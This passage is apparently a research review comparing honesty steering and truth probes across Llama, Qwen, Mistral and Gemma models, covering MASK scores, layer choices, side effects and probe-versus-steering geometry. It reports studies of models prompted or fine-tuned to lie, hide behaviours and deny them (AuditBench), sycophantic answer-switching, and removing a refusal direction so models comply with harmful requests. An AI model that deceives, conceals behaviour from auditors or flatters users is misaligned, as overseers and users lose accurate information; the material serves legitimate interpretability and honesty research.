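Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on 112 new scenarios with a system prompt that told the model to be dishonest. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, scored each reply for honesty from 0 to 100, and counted leaving out the failure as dishonest. For each rule, they picked the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as the honestly prompted model's. They then ran MASK with the same settings.

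| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Own scenarios: honest prompt, unsteered | 93 | 94 |
| Own scenarios: dishonest prompt, unsteered | 24 | 31 |
| … with fixed rule | 75 | 80 |
| … with target rule | 77 | 66 |
| … with mirror rule | 62 | 54 |
| MASK: unsteered | 53.6 | 63.2 |
| … with fixed rule | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| … with target rule | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| … with mirror rule | 75.5 | 76.0 |
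| Layer used for honesty | 26 of 80 | 32 of 64 |
| Strengths (fixed, target, mirror) | 4, 36, 4 | 5, 36, 4 |
| MMLU change with target rule | about −16 | less than 1 |

The MASK figures are the better evidence. The researchers apparently chose the settings on the same 112 scenarios they report, which favours the steered scores. Unlike Góral and colleagues, they did no tuning on MASK. The vector also came from scenarios about a model's own mistakes, whereas MASK mostly tests statements about facts. In Llama, the gains were largest where the model had to misstate facts it knew or had in its prompt, and smaller for statistics.

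Llama gained more than Qwen, as in the earlier experiments. Qwen's higher starting score only partly explains this, because steering also closed more of Llama's gap to a perfect MASK score (47–59%, compared with 35–42% for Qwen). But with only one model per family, the difference could equally be due to size or generation, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters and the Qwen model is newer.

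The rules also rank differently in the two models. On the researchers' own scenarios, the target and fixed rules perform about equally in Llama, given standard errors of about three points, while the fixed rule is 14 points ahead in Qwen. On MASK, the target rule leads in Llama, but the three rules score too closely to rank in Qwen.

Neither model has one best rule for every behaviour. Herbster and colleagues also steered both models away from insults and from dismissive replies to people in distress. In Llama, the fixed rule restored the most and the mirror rule the least for both behaviours. Qwen reversed the order, with the mirror rule restoring the most, although that rule had been its weakest for honesty.

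Both models scored much higher for honesty when the researchers steered the prompt as well as the reply. Steering only the reply lowered the target rule's honesty score in Llama from 77 to 42 and the fixed rule's score in Qwen from 80 to 45. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the model starts to write. If so, part of what looks like honesty may be a weaker response to the system prompt. Steering in a random direction of the same strength would help measure this effect, but the paper has no such control.

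### Layers differ more than strengths

Across the behaviours, the best layers to steer in Llama were between 23 and 32 of 80, or 29–40% of the way up. In Qwen the best was layer 32 of 64, halfway up. Matching Llama's honesty layer by relative depth would have meant steering Qwen at layer 21, which is 11 layers too low. Herbster and colleagues conclude that layers do not transfer between architectures and that every new model needs its own sweep.

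The sweep can take fairly little compute. They found that the first and last layers respond poorly whatever the rule, so a researcher can concentrate on the middle layers, and the differences between layers are large enough to show up on a small test set. The depths are also close to those that Tan and colleagues found in older Llama and Qwen models. Relative depth within a family is therefore a sensible place to start, though the comparison covers only two Qwen models.

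Strengths matched better between the two models, with the same strength chosen in six of nine comparisons (three rules for each of three behaviours), including all three for the target rule. One plausible reason is that the rules express strength in units taken from each model's own activations, such as the gap between honest and dishonest replies.

Some of the agreement between the models may come from the limits of the search. The researchers tried the target rule only up to 36 and the mirror rule only up to 4, and both models ended up at those limits for honesty. Qwen's fixed rule also ended up at its limit of 5. The true optimum may be higher, and may differ between the two models.

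### Why the target rule harmed Llama and not Qwen

Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. Honesty steering lowered its score by 3.3 points with the mirror rule, about 13 points with the fixed rule, and 16.4 points with the target rule. The target rule changed Qwen's score by at most about 0.6 points.

Steering also made Llama's everyday answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares two replies to an ordinary request, so a steered model that answers as well as the unsteered one should win half the time against it. Llama won about 42% of comparisons with the mirror rule and only about 9% with either of the others. Yet its coherence scores in the honesty test stayed between 87 and 89 out of 100, against 95 for the honestly prompted model, so text can evidently remain fluent while the answers get much worse.

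Herbster and colleagues blame the position of the threshold. The probe was trained on honest and dishonest replies about failures, and that training doesn't determine where activations from an exam question or a recipe should fall. In Llama, many of these activations fall near or below the threshold. The target rule treats those below the threshold as dishonest and moves them to the target, while the mirror rule barely moves those near the threshold. In the worked example, an activation at −0.1 ended up at 22.4 under the target rule and at 0.7 under the mirror rule.

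This explains the mirror rule's small losses in Llama. If neutral text in Qwen falls on the honest side, it also explains why the target rule is harmless there. The researchers could test this directly by lowering Llama's threshold until neutral text lies above it, then checking whether the MMLU score recovers and honesty holds, but they have not reported doing so. If they are right, the same rule can be safe in one family and harmful in another because of the threshold alone, and anyone refitting it should check neutral text as well as honest and dishonest replies.

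The damage also makes one of the paper's most striking results harder to interpret. Language models played crewmates and impostors in a version of the game *Among Us*, where the impostors have to lie to win. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate in Llama rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. It also rose in Qwen. They left out the fixed rule because, they said, the other two restore honesty without measurable loss of capability, but their own MMLU results contradict this for the target rule in Llama. An impostor that has become worse at answering questions may also be worse at the game, so the 80% is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty.

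For Llama, the target rule improves MASK honesty the most but also lowers MMLU the most. With the mirror rule, MASK honesty is about 6 points lower than with the target rule, and MMLU is 13 points higher.

### The same vector on fine-tuned versions of Llama

The comparisons between Llama and Qwen all involve refitting, but Herbster and colleagues also applied the honesty vector from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B to further-trained versions of that model without refitting it.

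One of these was a model with *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The old vector raised MASK honesty to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule. Both scores are within two points of those for the same rules in the original model, so the vector seems to have lost very little of its effect. It corrected the broader misalignment less well, since 24.2% of answers were still misaligned under the target rule and 20.8% under the mirror rule.

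Herbster and colleagues infer from behaviour that fine-tuning "does not rotate the honesty direction", but a steering vector can keep working even if that direction rotates considerably. After a 30-degree rotation, a push along the old direction would still have 87% of its length along the new one (the cosine of 30 degrees). After a 60-degree rotation it would have half, which might be enough because these rules push so hard. Settling the question would require extracting a new vector from the misaligned model and computing its angle to the old one. Steering with the new vector would also show how much honesty, if any, is lost by reusing the old one.

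The second test used AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questions a model to try to discover its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 83–91% of cases with the Llama vector as one of its tools, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

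Discovering a hidden behaviour is useful to an auditor whatever causes the discovery, but it is less clear that the steered models were being more honest. A lie detector has to be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they state, and *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often fail this requirement. The three surveyed seven families of such models and, according to the accompanying post of the same title, found only limited evidence of the contrary belief in most. A model that denies its hidden behaviour may just have learned to deny it. It would help to steer an ordinary Llama in the same way and see how often it confesses to hidden behaviours that it doesn't have.

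Herbster and colleagues did not run either experiment on Qwen because they had the fine-tuned models only for Llama, so there is no evidence yet that reusing a vector within a lineage works equally well in other families. They also did not apply the Llama vector to Qwen or the Qwen vector to Llama.

### The dispute over whether honesty steering is weak

These results conflict with earlier work from Anthropic, in which steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (2025), by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, compared ways of making 32 dishonest models more honest. The best single method was fine-tuning the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. According to a summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average honesty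 rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

Herbster and colleagues reply that much of the gap comes from the training data and the choice of layer. They report cutting dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% in the Anthropic work. The 60% is for their best rule in Llama, while their weakest rule in Qwen cut dishonesty by 35%.

The data certainly differ. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that the Anthropic vector came from a single pair of texts. In both texts, the system prompt tells the model to be deceptive, and the model then admits its deceptive intent in one and denies it in the other. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios and replies that the model wrote itself.

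Their results support part of the reply. On MASK, the fixed rule did about as well as the two new rules, so the gains do not depend on selective steering, which leaves the vector, the layer and the strength as possible sources. On AuditBench, they did far better than the earlier steering tool on the same target models, so easier targets cannot explain the improvement. But they changed the data, the layer and the rule at once. Running the single-pair vector through their layer sweep would show how much the data matter.

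An independent check by Casademunt and colleagues is less encouraging for steering. They studied Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which their developer trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often state falsehoods about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge. The researchers tuned each technique on 10 questions and tested it on another 90, with more than 1,500 reference facts.

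Steering was less reliable than the top three techniques: fine-tuning on general honesty data, putting example questions and answers in the prompt, and having the model continue plain text instead of a chat. The single-pair steering vector and a difference-of-means vector from 306 pairs performed similarly.

More data therefore doesn't automatically help. A poor choice of layer is also an unlikely explanation, because the experiments tried steering at 50% and 75% of depth, and Herbster and colleagues found the best layer in a later Qwen at 50%. The kind of data could still matter. In each of the 306 pairs, the model gives the same true or false statement in both versions, and only the user's instruction to be accurate or inaccurate changes. The vector may therefore capture the instruction more than the act of lying.

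The censored Qwen's dishonesty also comes from its training rather than from a prompt telling it to lie, so a vector that works partly by weakening a dishonest instruction would have less effect on it. The AuditBench result is a reason not to read too much into this difference, since those models also conceal things because of their training.

In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover extracted a difference-of-means vector from cases where a model hid an inconvenient fact without being told to, for instance when playing a sales assistant with a defective product. Adding this vector made the model answer honestly even when explicitly instructed to keep lying. This fits the view that good data can make even simple steering effective.

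Herbster and colleagues show that honesty steering can have a large effect in a Llama and a Qwen model. They do not compare it with an honesty prompt or with fine-tuning on the same models, so their results do not contradict the Anthropic team's claim that those methods work better in the settings it tested.

### Why MASK scores from different studies do not line up

The steered scores of 76–81% here may not be comparable with the 30–38% that the Gaussian schedule reached in smaller models, because the two studies probably score MASK differently. Suppose a model gives 40 honest answers, 30 lies and 30 answers that are evasive or show no consistent belief. It scores 40% if only honest answers count and 70% if everything except a lie counts.

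Góral and colleagues seem to have used the stricter count. Herbster and colleagues define their score as the fraction of honest answers under a single pressure prompt, which sounds equally strict, but they call it the "honesty score", also the name of the usual, more lenient score. The choice of count also affects the claimed 60% cut in dishonesty, since under the strict count part of the cut could come from fewer evasions rather than fewer lies.

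The judges may differ too, since Herbster and colleagues do not name their MASK judge. Even within their paper, the unsteered Llama-3.3-70B scores 53.6% in one experiment and 56.3% in another. A difference of that size between two studies would therefore not be meaningful, and the 15% and 60% reductions in the dispute with Anthropic are comparable only if both teams counted and judged the same way. This problem does not affect gains measured within one experiment.

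### Smaller Qwen models and mixture-of-experts models

*Rift* (2026) found a direction that separates lies from honest answers well in several architectures, but subtracting it from Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations restored the truth in none of eight deceptive answers. Adding it to honest answers appeared to make the model lie in all eight cases, but the output was more incoherent than deceptive. For example, the model answered "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". With only eight cases, a method that worked 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of showing no successes.

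*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reported the opposite result in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is a second network that breaks a layer's computation into many features, each active on only a few inputs. The researchers identified 112 features related to deception, and when they turned down the ten most common, every deceptive reply became non-deceptive.

However, turning the same features *up* also made half of the deceptive replies non-deceptive. Steering in the wrong direction should not do that, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) includes six random directions for comparison, a control that most honesty experiments lack.

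Many large open models now use a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has several sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. Steering can work in such models. *MASCing* (2026) steered Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. However, the steering was meant to make them refuse harmful requests, not to make them honest. Casademunt and colleagues extended their best prompting techniques to models as large as Qwen3.5-397B but left out steering because of the models' size. None of these 2026 experiments steered a Mistral model towards honesty, so the evidence for that family still comes from the older Mistral-7B.

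### SteeringSafety: the best method changes with the model

Llama and Qwen also respond differently when steered towards goals other than honesty. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) refitted five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to make the models refuse less, hallucinate less and show less bias. They measured side effects on 18 datasets. Honesty was not a target. The closest was hallucination, which includes both contradicting a text in the prompt and inventing facts about the world.

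The benefit is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The side effect is the typical size (root mean square) of the changes in all the other behaviours. The score is the benefit divided by the side effect. A higher score is better, and a negative score means steering made hallucination worse.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
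|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, component removed (DIM) | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Difference of means, component reset to an average (ACE) | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Difference of means from multiple-choice answers, added (CAA) | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Principal component, added at one layer (PCA) | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| Principal component, added at many layers (LAT) | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

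The method with the best ratio in Qwen has the worst in Gemma, and the method with the best ratio in Llama also makes Gemma worse. The contrast is sharper for invented facts alone, where CAA and PCA improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50%, but essentially none of the five methods could steer Gemma or Qwen. Siu and colleagues had searched for the best layer and strength in each model, so the methods failed even when refitted.

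However, their search discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests by more than a small amount. Without this filter, steering against hallucination worked better but often had more than twice the side effects. Herbster and colleagues required only that the text be coherent, which may be one reason they found larger effects in both of their models.

The same steering can have opposite side effects in different models. Steering models away from contradicting the prompt made Gemma agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama more with right-leaning ones. Side effects on social behaviours such as flattery, and on moral and political judgements, averaged more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 points in the other two models. Reasoning scores hardly changed in any of the three, so testing only with exam questions would miss most of these side effects.

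Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembles the kind that needs it. For refusal and hallucination, this kept most of the benefit and reduced side effects. It worked badly for bias because the relevant prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it should not have. Llama's honesty threshold seems to have failed in much the same way.

Results were more consistent across model sizes within one family. The ranking of methods by this ratio was stable across Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, although effect sizes varied. ACE was best for refusal and hallucination in both the 3B and 7B models, and LAT was best for bias in all three. It may therefore be reasonable to choose a method for a larger Qwen model by testing on a smaller one of the same generation, but using Qwen results to choose a method for Gemma would have picked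 the worst one for hallucination.

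## Truth directions in small, large, base and instruction-tuned models

Steering a model towards the truth requires a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers have used probes to find such directions in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, though in weaker models the directions often work for only some topics. Instruction tuning leaves the direction for simple facts almost unchanged, but it changes how that direction relates to some kinds of lying. A missing truth direction is therefore probably not why steering works worse in some families than in others.

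### Which models pass the negation test

A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in China" may be detecting truth, or only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Negated statements help distinguish these possibilities, because "Paris is not in France" is false but still contains both names.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used this test on eight LaMA models and Mistral-7B-v0.1. For each of six topics, such as chemical symbols, Spanish vocabulary and the locations of cities, they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes scored above 0.5.

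| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4 | not reported |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. They count any score above 0.5 on a topic as a pass, which is a lenient threshold. Capability fits the results better than size, since Mistral-7B passed on four topics and Llama-2-7B, which has about as many parameters, passed on none. Instruction tuning changed the number of topics passed only in the largest model. The comparison includes no Qwen model.

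The truth directions come from training. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

A model that fails the negation test can still be steered. REAL improved Llama-2-7B's TruthfulQA score more than that of any other model Zhan and colleagues tested. A direction that works for only one kind of question may be enough to raise the score on a benchmark full of such questions.

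Bao and colleagues also found that probes they had trained on statements worked on questions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for both the MMLU exam and trivia questions. False examples in the prompt hardly affected Llama's probes, which classified the final answer with the earlier ones as context.

A probe like this can make answers more reliable without any steering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. This means it rejected about a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones.

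### More general directions in larger models

The link with size first appeared in the LLaMA-2 family. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on one set of simple statements and tested them on others. The probes generalised better in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models than in the 7-billion one. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

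Plots of the activations suggest why. For statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", the smallest model's activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a vector from one kind of comparison would push the other kind the wrong way. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

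Marks and Tegmark also checked that their probes did not simply detect likely text. In the 70B model, negated statements about cities tended to be less probable when they were true (a correlation of −0.63), yet probes often worked on negated statements. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did poorly overall.

Later work on deception covers Qwen as well, but the findings on small models conflict. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used probes on Llama and Qwen models to detect whether an argument was deceptive. Accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% in those above 7 billion. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that lie detectors were only very slightly better in larger models, across sizes from about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly identical in quality in Llama and Qwen models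 of the same size.

The two projects tested different kinds of deception, which may explain their conflicting results. Góral and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-1B's honesty score on MASK by 17 points, so a failed probe for deceptive arguments doesn't rule out honesty steering in small models.

### How far one kind of truth carries over to another

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for almost every kind of truth and others for only one. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared five types of truth:

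- definitional ("a triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether people generally regard an action as right)

They added two kinds of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with an invented user who has a doctorate and prefers a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The 70B model switched 8.5% of the time. For *expectation-inverted lying*, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

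Probes trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth. The labels in its training data reverse factual truth, so a score this far below 0.5 suggests that the probe had partly learned factual truth with the sign flipped.

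A probe trained on all the data together did well on every type, so there is a direction that covers them all, even though training on one type alone doesn't find it.

Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer from its similarity to a probe trained on the target data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot explained 98%:

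cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction. The near-perfect fit is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores correlate strongly with an accurate probe's will also be accurate. But the comparison does show that two directions with a low cosine similarity can still classify statements in much the same way.

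### Post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of truth

Post-training (instruction and preference training) partly causes the separation between sycophantic lying and ordinary falsehood. Probes trained on ordinary types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

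The evidence from Qwen is weaker. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, the shift appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The shift may be real in Qwen too, but it needs confirmation because it depends on this probe setting.

A steering vector derived from simple facts may therefore do little against sycophantic lying in a chat model, even if it worked better in the base model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also reports that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that just adding an instruction to judge correctness changes how well a probe generalises.

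To look for specialised directions, Ying and colleagues took one type of truth at a time, such as definitional truth, and removed everything in the activations that a linear probe could use to recognise it. They then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still worked on the type they were trained on and on some others, but failed completely on the rest. The types therefore seem to share some directions but not all.

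They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with a general direction and with several specialised ones, and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. The specialised directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the odds. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, a decrease of about 7% in the odds.

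Both effects are small, and the experiment has no random direction for comparison. The specialised directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer most where that preference was already strong, and had minimal effect where the model favoured the wrong answer.

### A base model's truth vector works in its tuned versions

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each version, they computed a truth vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements. The vectors from base and tuned Llama had a high cosine similarity.

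In the steering test, the model read a statement such as "The city of Paris is in China" and had to label it TRUE or FALSE. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE on false statements before steering, and D′ the same after steering. The effect of pushing towards TRUE is

effect = (D′ − D) / (1 − D)

The effect is 0 if steering leaves D unchanged and 1 if the model then gives TRUE a probability of 1. For example, if steering raises D from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8. A similar formula measures the effect of steering true statements towards FALSE.

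Du and colleagues tested the vector on each of six topics in turn, computing it each time from the other five. The table gives the average effect over the six.

| Tuned model | Base model with its own vector | Tuned model with its own vector | Tuned model with the base vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 fine-tune | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
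| Mistral-7B-v0.3-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The base vector worked at least as well as the tuned model's own vector in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its slight advantage may be due only to its greater length, since the researchers did not scale the vectors to the same length. The result is still direct evidence that a vector can be reused within a lineage, in both Mistral and Llama. Herbster and colleagues similarly found that their honesty vector kept nearly all its effect in a fine-tuned Llama. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) examines whether tuned models also inherit their truth-related attention heads.

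The model only had to label simple statements, so the results don't show that a vector from the base model would make a tuned model's open-ended answers more truthful or keep it honest under pressure. Du and colleagues also dropped a third-party fine-tune of Mistral from this analysis because probes in it did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning may therefore not always preserve a usable truth direction, and the table covers only the models where it did.

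### Refusal vectors transfer much less well

The same researchers made a refusal vector from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction from a tuned model's activations to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, or added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that each tuned model refused.

| Tuned model and test | Unsteered | Own vector | Base vector |
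|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests, direction removed | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, harmful requests, direction removed | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests, direction added | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless requests, direction added | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, harmless requests, direction added | 3 | 68 | 27 |

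The base vector was almost useless in Llama and Gemma, but removing it from Qwen cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing Qwen's own vector did. Du and colleagues still count Qwen, along with the other two, as evidence that post-training changes the refusal direction. The contrast between truth and refusal is clear in Llama, the only model in which they tested both.

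A likely reason for the contrast is that models learn to distinguish true from false statements in pretraining but learn to refuse mostly in post-training. The base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests. Honesty under pressure could fall in between, because it depends on both the model's knowledge and tendencies from post-training, such as deferring to users. Post-training can also affect steering for other purposes. In the re-test by Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors worked better on average in tuned models.

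### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

A probe has to tell two groups of activations apart, while a steering vector has to move an activation from one group to the other. The best directions for these two tasks can be quite different.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. False statements average (0, 0) and true ones average (3, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 1). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. A probe does better if it gives less weight to the noisier first number, and the best one points along (1, 3). If the noise is normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the difference of means.

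When the probe is used as a steering vector, though, only 60% of a push along it moves the activation in the direction from false to true, because the cosine of the angle between (1, 3) and (3, 1) is 0.6.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all post-trained. They used a range of directions between a probe and the difference of means:

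w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the groups, I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number. A small λ gives a direction that discounts noise, like the probe in the example, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. For a fair comparison, the steering strength was set so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

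The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, while the difference of means scored 0.60–0.89. But when used to steer towards true answers on TruthfulQA, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. Across ten layers in each model and both concepts, steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means in 59 of 60 cases. This pattern seems to hold across families, so the difference of means is a sensible first choice in a new model.

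Probe vectors can still work if they point in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. The probe vectors of Herbster and colleagues have a cosine similarity with the difference of means of 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. By the reasoning in the toy example, they would waste about 6% and 20% of the push. A stronger push could make up for this, but with more side effects.

The gap between probing and steering may also shrink in larger models. Marks and Tegmark took directions from statements about cities and used them to change whether a model classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or true statements like false ones.

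| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (logistic regression) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means, likely against unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two directions were about equally accurate as probes but had very different effects in the 13B model. In the 70B model, the probe did about as well as the difference of means. The direction in the last row did poorly as a truth probe but still had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it had this effect because true statements about Spanish vocabulary are also much more probable than false ones.

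Besides noise, the gap can arise because a probe uses directions that have little influence on later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to influential directions lowered their median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but greatly improved steering. Information can also be present in a form that doesn't line up with the model's output. In that case, difference-of-means steering fails too, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*.

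A direction may also overlap with what the model needs to do the task. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, 88% of the signal that separated the groups was shared with task-relevant computation. The probe's confidence in an answer did not correlate with how much steering helped (r = −0.002).

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) are more optimistic that probe quality predicts whether an intervention will work. They looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer because the user objects. Among eight tuned Qwen and Llama models, they found a usable direction only in those with at least 7 billion parameters. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUROC was 0.78, made the model give up correct answers about a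 quarter less often, a drop of 4.8 percentage points. Removing it from Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUROC was 0.71, had no detectable effect.

The difference between these two models is probably not due to chance. The researchers also cite Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction failed their quality check, as a case with no effect. But the estimate for that model was a 2.1-point reduction, with a confidence interval from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase, so the true effect could be as large as the one in the 7B model. Three models are too few to establish that better probes mean better interventions.

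### Is it the family or the tuning?

Much of the evidence for differences between families comes only from tuned models. Góral and colleagues steered seven tuned models, Herbster and colleagues two, Sadeghi and Becker three, and Aamir and Bin Adil eight. Developers tune their models differently, so a difference between tuned Llama and tuned Qwen could come from pretraining, tuning, or both.

Gaussian honesty steering by Góral and colleagues improved Llama-3.1-8B by 17.2 points and Qwen-2.5-7B by 6.9. Qwen may have been harder to steer even before instruction tuning. Alternatively, steering might have improved both base models by about 12 points, with tuning then adding 5 in Llama and removing 5 in Qwen. Testing more tuned models from the same developers would not show which explanation is right.

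Separating the two requires base and tuned versions of models from at least two families. Three experiments include such models, and each uses a different measure of the effect of steering.

| Experiment | Models | Effect in base models | Effect in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues: gain on TruthfulQA (MC1) | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4, 6.1 | 8.5, 4.2 |
| Du and colleagues: effect on TRUE/FALSE verdicts | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 0.74, 0.66 | 0.76, 0.73 |
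| *Tracing Moral Foundations*: responsiveness to moral steering | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 0.41, 0.13 | 1.42, 2.62 |

In the first experiment, the gap between Llama and Qwen already existed in the base models, and tuning reduced the gain by about 31% in both. This is some evidence that the models really differed before tuning, although Llama 2 is also more than a year older than Qwen2.5. In the second, tuning roughly halved the gap between Llama and Mistral. In the third, the base Llama model responded more strongly to moral steering than the base Mistral model, but tuning reversed the order.

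Moral steering and truthfulness steering are different interventions, so a reversal in one may not occur in the other. Nobody has yet made the comparison for honesty on MASK.

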